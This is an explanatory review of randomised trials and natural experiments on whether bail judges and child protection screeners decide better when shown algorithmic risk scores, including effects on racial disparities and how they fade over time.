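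If the leniency is deliberate, some of the 24% gain in the simulation may not be achievable. Suppose a judge detains a 40-year-old when the risk is above 0.3, but thinks jail does twice as much harm to a 19-year-old and so uses a threshold of 0.6. The judge releases a 19-year-old with a risk of 0.5 and detains a 40-year-old with a risk of 0.4. Swapping the two decisions would leave the jail population unchanged and prevent 0.1 crimes on average. In a simulation that counts only crime, the swap would look like the correction of an error, even though the judge estimated both risks perfectly.

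Bail judges are not supposed to weigh blame, because the defendant has not been convicted. But Stevenson and Doleac expect judges' reluctance to jail teenagers to carry over to bail, and conclude that earlier research probably overestimated how often judges predict wrongly.

### The trial in Dane County

The Virginia study had to compare groups of offenders that the tool had created. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Dane County trial, the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in court. A clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and the judge received a printout with the Public Safety Assessment only if the case number was even. Either way, the judge had the arresting officer's sworn statement and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

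The judge had to choose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court, and the printout recommended one of the two. The analysis covers 1,891 people arrested in the first year of the trial, counting only each person's first case. It treats the court as a single decision-maker, so it can't show whether some judges use a score better than others.

Simple percentages from the published counts show how the printout changed decisions.

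| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Defendants who missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Defendants with new criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |

As in Virginia, the judge was equally harsh overall but shifted some harsh decisions from people with low scores to people with high ones. Missed court dates and new crimes hardly changed. Imai and colleagues also found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient to women and stricter with high-scoring men, but only about 400 of the defendants were women.

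Ben-Michael and colleagues used an updated version of these data to test whether the judge's decisions had become more accurate. They used the subtraction explained earlier to estimate the change in how often the judge erred, either by ordering cash bail needlessly or by giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. They found no significant change.

They describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the trial rules out only a large benefit from the printout and could easily have missed a modest but useful one. The counts from the first analysis imply that the error rate for new crimes fell by 1.7 points, with a 95% interval of about seven points on either side. The printout raised agreement with the tool by 5.6 points. If it only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed 5.6% of decisions. If 60% of those changes were right, the error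 rate would fall by just 1.1 points, and a trial would need to be many times larger to detect that reliably.

### Would the tool have done better alone?

Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put upper and lower limits on how well the tool would have done alone, because nobody knows who was right when the judge was harsher than the tool. A simple calculation shows that these limits are still informative.

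Without the printout, the tool was harsher than the judge in 20.7% of cases and more lenient in 9.4%. If a quarter of the people it treated more harshly went on to commit a crime, its harsher recommendations would have been right in 5.2% of all cases and wrong in 15.5%, putting it 10.3 points behind the judge. Even if it were right every time it was more lenient, it would gain back only 9.4 points and still make more errors than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range further by also using the outcomes of people whom the judge released after seeing the printout.

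In the actual data, the tool alone would have ordered cash bail needlessly far more often than the judge did. Whether this makes it worse overall depends on how bad a needless order is compared with failing to order cash bail for someone who then offends or misses court. For new violent crime, the judge alone was preferable if a needless order was at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed offender. At that ratio, cash bail is justified only when the chance of a new violent crime is above about 26%. For missed court dates, the ratio was 1.63, which corresponds to a chance of about 62%. Below these ratios the data were inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

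This result is limited evidence against the predictions because it also depends on the county's choice of threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's recommendations, which called for cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge ordered it in about 25%. The county could have made the tool more lenient by changing its table of recommendations, without changing any scores.

The team also asked Llama 3, a language model, to decide the same cases from the tool's inputs. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. Llama 3 is now very old, so this result is weak evidence about current models. The judge also saw the officer's statement, which Llama 3 was not given.

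Finally, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases where the printout helped. The best simple rule was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a flag for violence. That rule would have cut the error rate by only one percentage point compared with never showing the printout.

### A different result in Utah

The newer trial in Utah suggests that the effect of a score depends on how harsh judges are to begin with. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool, unlike the judge in Dane County, who was more lenient than the tool used there. In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues report on 9,855 first arrests in Utah. Judges ordered release without cash bail in 18.3% of cases without the printout and 23.6% with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

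For every 100 defendants, the printout led to 5.3 more releases without cash bail. By the same subtraction, about 4.5 more people were released and not rearrested within two years, and about 0.8 more were released and rearrested. The additional releases therefore had a rearrest rate of about 16%, with a rough 95% interval from 4% to 27%. A court that would accept a 30% risk of rearrest before requiring cash bail should regard this as an improvement, but a court with a 10% threshold probably should not.

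These are raw figures, and Imai and colleagues warn that such comparisons don't show how often judges decided correctly. In particular, cash bail may not prevent a rearrest, since many people pay it and go home. If it prevents few rearrests, the 16% understates the case for the extra releases. The share of all defendants who were rearrested was about 0.8 percentage points higher with the printout, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

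### Do the effects last?

Scores may change judges' decisions only temporarily. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied Travis County, Texas, where a risk assessment policy took effect overnight. This created a cut-off in time, like the cut-off in score in Virginia. The policy increased the use of non-monetary bonds by 6.5% and reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not rise, though there was suggestive evidence that nonviolent crime did.

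Judges may have lost interest once the policy was no longer new, or decided that the score added little to what they already knew. Virginia's judges also used their tool less over time, which makes a purely local explanation less likely. But a fading effect is harder to measure than an immediate one, because other things in a courthouse also change over two months.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review mainly covers research up to 2025, conclude that decision aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The Utah counts are consistent with that, although a change of 5.3 points is large when fewer than one in five defendants had been released without cash bail. Effects are also not always small for defendants whose scores fall near the cutoff between recommendations. In Kentucky, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in these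 marginal cases.

### Which judges override well?

Judges who override a recommendation may have information the tool lacks, or they may be making the mistakes it was meant to prevent. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines which is more common, using 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges from 2016 to 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Every judge saw a report with risk scores and a recommendation. The judges detained 12% of the people whom the tool recommended releasing, and released 54% of those whom it recommended detaining.

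A judge may override a tool just because he or she wants to release more people or fewer. To set this aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of them miss court or are arrested again. The researchers find the score below which 80% of all defendants fall, and estimate how many of those people would have caused trouble if released. If the answer is 14%, the judge's choices have cost four points. In symbols, the cost is

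Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate),

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A negative value means that the judge chose better than the algorithm.

Some of the people whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. The city assigns judges to shifts in a way that makes each defendant's judge close to random. For all defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below that score were released.

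By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with a standard error of 6 points. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the standard error is 14 points.

The city's judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7% if everyone had been released. Detention still prevented some misconduct, since releasing everyone would have raised the number of incidents per 100 defendants from 13.2 to 14.7. But the estimate implies that the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, well below the rate among those released.

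That remarkable claim about the judges depends heavily on where the line ends. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. Within the usual margin of two standard errors, the implied rate for jailed defendants could be anything from zero to about 21%, and a rate near the top of that range would make the judges' choices look quite sensible. Without the random assignment of judges, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

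Even so, there is good reason to take the main result seriously. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The ranking of judges was also fairly stable. A judge who did one point worse than another in the first half of the data did about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so the differences in skill seem to be real.

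What the better judges have in common is less clear. Angelova and colleagues sorted judges into two groups, but the "high-skill" group includes anyone whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members may well do worse than the algorithm. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and had similar experience, politics and legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only clear difference among the eight characteristics tested, so it could be due to chance.

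The groups differed more in how they used information that the tool lacked. A second model predicted each group's decisions from the facts the tool used. High-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the high-skill judges had good reasons when they departed from their usual pattern. Low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from pretrial staff. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

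In a survey, high-skill judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while low-skill judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the good overrides came from relevant knowledge.

These results don't show whether the score helped, because all 62 judges saw it in every case. The study compares judges who have a score with an algorithm deciding alone. A judge who does worse than the algorithm could still be doing much better than they would without a score.

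### What "better" means

These studies measure different things, and they depend to different degrees on the idea that a judge's only aim is to prevent misconduct.

| Place | What counts as better | Effect of a second aim on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Less reoffending or less incarceration | Lack of progress may reflect choice instead of failure |
| Dane County | Fewer needless cash bail orders and fewer missed offenders | Some "errors" may be deliberate |
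| Utah | Enough harmless releases for each rearrest | The acceptable rate may differ between defendants |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Less misconduct at the same release rate | A low-skill judge may be a good forecaster |
| Travis County | Less detention without more crime | Little, because the standard belongs to the policy |

The assumption matters most in the mid-Atlantic city, where Angelova and colleagues infer poor prediction from the results of judges' choices. They defend it by arguing that the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. They also checked whether other aims could explain the results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Low-skill judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

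The results were similar within age groups. A judge who spares the young at the expense of the old should do worse than the algorithm when all defendants are pooled, but not when young and old defendants are analyzed separately. So leniency to the young probably explains little of the judges' poor performance in this city. Aims that vary within an age group, such as keeping a parent at home or a worker in a job, are harder to rule out.

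Even a judge with such an aim would depart from the institutional goal, because the city's law doesn't allow it. In that sense the overrides made decisions worse, whatever the judges' reasons. In Virginia, by contrast, the law lets a judge treat youth as a reason for mercy. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac say the departures from the tool suggest "alternative objectives". We can't tell from reoffending alone whether those sentences were good ones.

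How to improve overrides depends on why judges make them. A judge who misjudges risk might learn from feedback on how past defendants behaved, but that feedback wouldn't help a judge who already knows the risk and thinks a young defendant should be released anyway.

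## Do child protection workers decide better when they see a score?

The best evidence that a risk score can improve officials' decisions comes from child protection. In a Colorado trial, children had fewer hospital visits of the kinds linked to abuse and neglect when the team handling their report could see a score. The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often with the score than without it, so they didn't achieve this by obeying it. In a Pennsylvania trial, officials directed more help to the highest-scoring children, and that seems to have worked too. In a third trial, workers saw the score only after a first discussion and rarely changed their minds.

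### What a screening team decides

American child protection agencies receive about four million reports of alleged maltreatment a year and can't visit every family, so workers have to decide, usually within minutes, which reports to screen in.

Risk is only part of the decision to investigate. In Colorado, a team must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record, but it should not investigate a family with a long record if the new allegation wouldn't count as abuse or neglect under state law. Colorado's scores are based mainly on a family's past contact with child protection and leave out the new allegation, so a team that followed the score alone would sometimes break the law.

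Researchers can observe more here than they can in the courts, because hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not an investigator has visited.

Three randomised trials have tested risk scores in child protection agencies. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) covers 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the third trial, from Douglas County, Colorado, in 2025. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues then analysed transcripts of the Douglas County teams at work in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026).

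| | Large Colorado county | Northampton County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Screening teams of about five | Supervisors | Screening teams |
| When they saw it | After hearing the allegation, before discussing it | With the case records, when choosing cases for closer scrutiny | After a first discussion and assessment |
| Change in decisions | No more investigations, overall or at high scores | More foster placements and services at the highest predicted risk | Slightly more investigations of high-risk reports |
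| Change for children | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later referrals | Too little data to tell |

### Fewer injuries without more investigations

In the large Colorado county, three or four teams of social workers met every weekday morning to go through new reports. Someone read out the allegation, and then one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the child's score. Scores ran from 1 to 20 and rose with the chance of entering foster care within two years, which was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at 20. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do.

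Grimon and Mills randomised households, and a family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams looked up every family in the tool, but it showed no score for the control group. Both groups went through the same routine, so any benefit must come from seeing a score. Using the tool was voluntary, but teams wrote down the score in 73% of the cases where one was available.

The researchers measured harm by linking the children to statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, confirmed maltreatment, and deliberate injuries. They left out visits in the first 30 days after a report because an investigation can lead to a medical visit.

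Injury admissions were 21% lower when teams could see the score, at about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect) was 0.068, and the 95% interval runs from 43% lower to 2% higher. An index combining all six kinds of visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score, with a p-value of 0.046.

This is decent evidence of a benefit, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the declines was individually significant at the 5% level. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar estimates, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. The clearest result is that 60% fewer children ended up in the worst 1% on the index, but this comparison was not in the original plan.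 Neither foster placements nor repeat reports about the same children changed significantly.

Teams investigated about 30% of the children whether or not they saw a score. Seeing the score also didn't make them favour high-scoring children, because children with the same score had almost the same chance of being investigated either way.

That is surprising for a score that predicts harm, but there are sensible reasons for it. Workers can often decide from the new allegation, which the score doesn't include. The agency also already knows many high-scoring families well. Investigators had visited 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the report, and another visit may have added little.

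### Which children did the teams choose instead?

A score can help children without changing how often teams investigate at each score level. Suppose a team can investigate 30 of 100 reported children. Four of the 20 children with high scores are in danger now, as are six of the 80 with low scores.

Without the score, the team investigates 6 high-scoring and 24 low-scoring children, which is 30% of each group, and reaches 3 of the 10 children in danger. With the score, it investigates the same number from each group but chooses more carefully within each, and reaches 7. Someone who compared only scores with decisions would wrongly conclude that the score had no effect.

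Grimon and Mills believe something like this happened. Their main evidence is that, among children the teams decided not to investigate, harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen a score. Since nobody investigated these children, the researchers infer that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

This test adds less evidence than it seems to. If chance had put slightly safer children in the group with scores, harm would have been lower both overall and among the children nobody investigated, even if the teams had chosen no better than before. The two groups looked alike on the characteristics the researchers could measure, including earlier hospital visits, but the p-values are so close to the threshold that a small chance difference between the groups would be enough to make the results significant.

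The investigators' findings are better evidence. They found an injury in about 11% of the children they investigated when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. If chance had put safer children in the group with scores, injuries should have been rarer in that group. The investigators didn't normally see the score, so they probably weren't just looking harder. Among children with scores of 16 to 20, teams that saw the score also shifted their investigations towards those with more hospital visits in the previous six months, although the teams had no access to medical records.

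Better choices can reduce harm only if investigations protect children, and a rough calculation suggests that the protection would have to be large. If the 70% of children whom nobody investigated were safer by 0.06 standard deviations, the other 30% must have been at greater risk by about 0.14. But that 30% ended up slightly better off than the children investigated in the control group, so each investigation would have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than one in the control group. That is over a third of the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and those who did not. This seems a lot to expect from sending investigators to different families, which is a reason to suspect that the true benefit is smaller than the estimate.

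### Did the score free attention for the present?

Grimon and Mills's explanation is that the score saved the team some reading. A family may have years of reports, and finding and adding them up takes time that the team could spend on the new allegation. With the history summarised in a score, the team can ask what has changed since. The workers knew that the score covered only history, so they knew which part of the judgement was left to them.

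The pattern of benefits fits this explanation. Almost all the reduction in harm came from complicated reports, such as those where the team's notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Allegheny County wanted its tool to help in similar cases, when what the caller said was insufficient or inconclusive. But without the score, children in Colorado's complicated reports also came to more harm than those in other reports, so there was more harm to prevent.

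The meeting notes provide weaker support. Teams that saw a score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time. The researchers' list of time words includes "new" and "current", but also "prior", "past" and "previous". The increase could therefore mean that the score led teams to talk more about the family's history, which is not what the explanation predicts. Discussions didn't become noticeably shorter or longer, so teams must have spent any time they saved on other parts of the same conversation.

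### Could the county have let the score decide?

The trial had no group in which the county chose whom to investigate by score alone, because the law wouldn't allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how well such a rule could have done at best, by supposing that the county had investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children in the control group.

When the team and the score would have made the same choice, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. When the team had investigated a child whom the score would not have selected, the researchers assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the score. When only the score would have selected a child, they subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation from the child's actual harm, and tried a range of values for that benefit.

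Even with these favourable assumptions, the score alone did slightly worse than teams that could see it, unless an investigation reduced harm by a full standard deviation or more. The difference could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the teams probably did better than the score would have alone. Their data support the more modest conclusion that automation would have brought little or no extra benefit.

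The researchers also considered a rule like Allegheny's, which sends the highest-scoring reports to investigation by default. When teams could not see the score, children who scored 20 but were not investigated later came to more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. When teams could see it, the difference was only 0.1. Teams that saw the score seem to have already found many of the children such a rule is meant to catch, although the improvement has a p-value of 0.07.

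### Which differences between groups are uncertain?

Grimon and Mills also report that the score roughly halved several disparities, and these results need more caution than the overall reduction in harm.

| Disparity | Estimated change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to Black children compared with others | 62% smaller | 0.55 |
| Harm to Hispanic children compared with others | 82% smaller | 0.16 |
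| Harm to girls compared with boys | 80% smaller | 0.10 |
| Harm to children in low-income families compared with others | 55% smaller | 0.17 |
| Extra investigations of Black children with below-median scores | From 43 percentage points to 2 | 0.03 |

All four changes in harm could be due to chance. The researchers still argue from the estimates that wider gaps are unlikely for Hispanic children, girls and low-income families, but they don't make this claim for Black children.

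The evidence for a change in investigations looks stronger, but the whole trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. When the researchers added hospital records to identify children's race, the estimated fall shrank from 40 points to 22 and was no longer significant. It was also not significant in the analysis they had planned in advance, which used the full 1-to-20 score instead of dividing children into two groups at the median score.

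Letting the score decide might have created its own disparities. In the researchers' simulation, it would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams' decisions did without a score.

### Why did more help for high-scoring children also work?

In the Northampton County trial, the supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received a risk score with the usual case records. Baron and colleagues found that the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

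The officials were making different decisions from those in Colorado, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A Colorado team decides whether to investigate, and the law ties that choice closely to the new allegation. Placements and services also require deciding how much to do for a family. A long history may justify more support even when it doesn't justify another investigation. The score could then help in Colorado by improving choices among children with similar scores, and in Northampton by shifting help towards children with higher scores.

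The supervisors may also have had more to learn from the score itself than the Colorado teams did. If the supervisors had been underestimating the risk to children with long histories, a high score would raise their estimate and lead them to act in some of these cases. The Colorado teams may already have had a fair idea of which families had troubled histories. This is a guess, because neither trial recorded what officials believed before they saw the score.

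Fewer later referrals are weaker evidence of safety than fewer hospital visits, because a referral depends on someone deciding to make a report. Allegheny County DHS stopped having its model predict later referrals because a high score could reflect problems other than serious abuse or neglect. In the Colorado trial, hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell while later referrals hardly changed.

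The extra placements could also have directly caused part of the fall in Northampton. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents who were reported, and so is less likely to be named in another report about them. The child may well be safer, but removing a child from home is a severe step with its own harms, which a count of referrals doesn't measure.

### A score that arrives after the first discussion

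The Douglas County trial used a similar tool, also built from past records and scored from 1 to 20, but found much smaller effects. In Eiermann and colleagues' summary, teams that saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became slightly shorter, but that pandemic disruption left the trial with too little data to detect effects on children.

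The transcripts help to explain why so little changed. They cover 207 reports, and teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each. Workers first reviewed the family's history and the new report, then discussed what to do. Teams with access to the tool looked up the score only after this discussion, and were then supposed to consider it in their final decision.

The teams' response depended on whether the score matched their view. When it did, they accepted it without question and moved on. One worker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team criticise a score that matched its view.

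Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described such scores as useless. The display showed the percentage of children placed in foster care at each score, so a team could have chosen a percentage above which it would investigate. No team did this in the transcripts, which may have been reasonable because the percentages differed only moderately in the middle of the range. Every score below 9 meant a risk of less than 5%.

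When workers disagreed with the score, they looked for faults in it. They said that it gave too much weight to old events or to factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. This resembles the selective adherence seen in experiments with police officers, but some of the objections were sound. The tool did leave out the new report. In four cases, workers screened out a report because the family was already in contact with social workers or a parent had been referred for substance abuse counselling. A new investigation might have achieved little in those cases.

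Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had screened out a report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a worker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to ask colleagues already handling another report about the same child to follow up an allegation of sexual abuse.

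The true rate of changes was higher than two in 207, because only some of the 207 teams' discussions included a score. A transcript also shows a change only if the team had already stated a decision, so a worker who was undecided and quietly became more worried after seeing the score would not count.

The researchers also found no relation between scores and decisions (β = −0.02, p = 0.72), where β is the change in the log-odds of an investigation for each extra point on the score. The standard error of 0.04 is large enough that the odds of investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about one-sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1, consistent with the data. Even a precise estimate of zero wouldn't show that the score was useless, because the Colorado teams in Grimon and Mills's trial also investigated at much the same rate whatever the score, and children there seem to have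 benefited.

The timing of the score may explain why the two Colorado trials differed. A team that sees the score before discussing the case can use it to decide what to talk about, whereas a team that has already reached a view can only keep or reverse it, and reversing it means admitting a mistake in front of colleagues. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the counties also differed in their staff, training and families. A single agency could test it by showing the score before the discussion for a random half of reports and after the discussion for the rest.

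### What did workers do when the score was wrong?

A software fault in Allegheny County shows what workers can do when a score is wrong. Until February 2019, the system sometimes miscalculated a family's details when producing a score, often recording zero instead of the number of past events. Many families therefore received scores that were too low. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had access to the correct records in the county's database.

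*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used this accident to study overrides and found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined the same fault in 14,475 referrals. Among referrals that showed the same score and had similar recorded characteristics, screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct.

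So screeners were using information beyond the displayed score. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. In the same comparison, such scores reduced investigations by only about four points, and by less in simpler versions. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about avoiding missed cases than needless investigations. In the threshold model, a screener with a low threshold has more reason to look for danger behind a low score than to question a high one.

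The comparison holds the displayed score constant and measures what else the screeners knew, so it doesn't show how many families the wrong scores harmed. To find out how often the error misled screeners, a study would need to compare similar families whose correct scores were the same but whose displayed scores differed.

The fault also made scores too high more often for white children than for Black children. At the same displayed score, screeners investigated reports about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the fault, the difference was close to zero.

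### Does experience change how workers use the score?

Cheng and Chouldechova mainly asked whether experienced screeners use the score differently. They studied 28,736 referrals handled by 76 screeners. Eleven were senior staff who had worked at the hotline before the tool arrived, 16 were junior staff hired afterwards, and 49 were temporary.

Senior screeners investigated more often than junior ones at the same score, even when the cases had similar recorded characteristics. Junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones. On these estimates, the gap between the two groups shrinks from about 10 percentage points at a score of 1 to about 4 at a score of 20.

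So two families with the same score and similar allegations could still have different chances of an investigation, depending on who answered the call. The senior screeners may have been more cautious, or they may have noticed dangers that weren't in the records. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the gap.

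Experience made no clear difference to how well screeners compensated for the software fault. For reports outside the mandatory range, when the displayed score was too low, the investigation rate rose by about 14 percentage points among senior and temporary screeners and 15 among junior ones. New workers who had never done the job without a score seemed just as able to compensate for a low one, which is reassuring for an agency with high staff turnover. But the study measures patterns in decisions, not their quality, so it can't show whether the extra investigations protected children.

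### Do the effects fade?

The study covering the longest period comes from another large county in the western United States, which introduced a score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, screening teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) treat this difference as a natural experiment, using records up to September 2023. Vaithianathan also led the work on Allegheny's tool.

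The researchers conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports without investigating more high-risk ones. The share of reports labelled "low" risk that were investigated fell by an estimated 9 to 14 percentage points, depending on what else the analysis took into account. Low-risk families whom the teams did screen in were also more likely to receive an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. If low-risk families had been facing needless investigations, these changes would be a correction. Neither Colorado trial found such a correction among low-risk families as a whole.

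However, this evidence is much weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, so the raw difference is in the opposite direction. The researchers couldn't check whether the same gap existed before the tool arrived, because the timestamps from that period were too unreliable to tell morning from afternoon meetings, so they had to assume that the tool hadn't caused the differences between the sessions. They also describe the rate for low-risk reports inconsistently, as rising in one passage and falling in others.

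Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects shrank over time, much as the effects of scores on judges did in Texas and Virginia. Teams kept looking at the tool, and seem to have consulted it more often as time passed. They may have learned enough from it to apply the lessons without help, or they may have become used to checking the score and then deciding as they would have anyway.

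## Does showing a score widen or narrow gaps between social groups?

Researchers have found both effects. In experiments on bail and sentencing, and in Kentucky's courts, people responded to scores in ways that left Black or poor defendants relatively worse off. In child protection, gaps between Black and white families seem to have shrunk after agencies adopted a score. The clearest example is Allegheny County, where screeners had been investigating Black children more often than white children with the same score. A tool that pulled decisions towards the score reduced that difference. The cases of widening are harder to explain because the gaps grew between people with equal scores.

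### Three routes to a different gap

Scores may differ between groups because of real differences in risk, the way the model uses past records, or both. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examines a machine learning model for bail decisions in New York City. Although its training data left out race, the model would recommend release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Those 8 points made up 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations, so the whole gap was about 10 points.

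A score that recommends detention more often for one group than another widens the gap in a judge's decisions only if the judge's own gap was smaller than the score's. Suppose a judge's detention rates for two groups differ by 4 percentage points, the score's recommendations differ by 10, and the judge follows the recommendation in a random half of cases. The gap grows to 7 points. If the judge's own gap had been 16 points, the same score would have narrowed it to 13. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that racial disparities in Virginia might have increased slightly if judges had fully followed the sentencing tool.

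Officials may also respond differently to the same score depending on a person's group. Suppose a judge sees 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, and each group has 50 low scorers and 50 high scorers. Without scores, the judge detains 40 people from each group. With scores, the judge detains 25 high scorers from each group, but only 5 low scorers from group A and 15 from group B. The detention rate falls to 30% for group A and stays at 40% for group B, which opens a gap of 10 percentage points even though the two groups have the same scores.

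A score can also widen a gap by leading officials to give risk more weight, if the groups differ in measured risk. Suppose average risk is 5 points higher in one group, and each point of risk adds one percentage point to the chance of detention. The detention rates then differ by 5 percentage points. If seeing a score leads officials to add 1.5 percentage points for each point of risk, the gap rises to 7.5, even though they apply the same rule to everyone. In the simulation based on Green and Chen's later bail experiment, this kind of change added 1.9 points to the racial gap.

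### Do people treat equal scores equally?

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 members of the public to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. Each participant read 25 profiles from a pool of 500. The profiles stated the defendant's race, and a random group of participants also saw a risk score, which did not use race. Green and Chen measured the influence of the score on predictions about each defendant as

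I = (t − c) / (r − c),

where r is the score, c is the average prediction of people who did not see it, and t is the average prediction of people who did. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

When the score was lower than people's unaided predictions, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, it influenced people more if the defendant was Black (0.68) than if the defendant was white (0.54). Green and Chen call this difference a "disparate interaction".

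The effect is smaller than these figures suggest. Scores that raised predictions raised them by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference of about one point that could be chance (p = 0.076). An analysis that treated each prediction separately found a similar difference with a much lower p-value. The influence measure makes the difference look larger because it divides the change in a prediction by the gap between the score and the person's own prediction, and that gap averaged only about 11 points.

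People who saw the score also departed from it unevenly, predicting a higher risk than the score 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. Race had no clear link with these departures once Green and Chen accounted for other characteristics. Participants seem to have raised their predictions for people with earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the score had already counted. Black defendants had more of these on average, so counting them twice hurt Black defendants more, even if nobody was responding to race directly.

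It is less clear that the score caused this problem. People who see no score may also give too much weight to a criminal record, and comparing predictions with the score reveals only the bias that remained, so it can't show how much the score added. The score improved accuracy about equally for both groups, closing 59% of the distance between people's unaided accuracy and the model's for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants.

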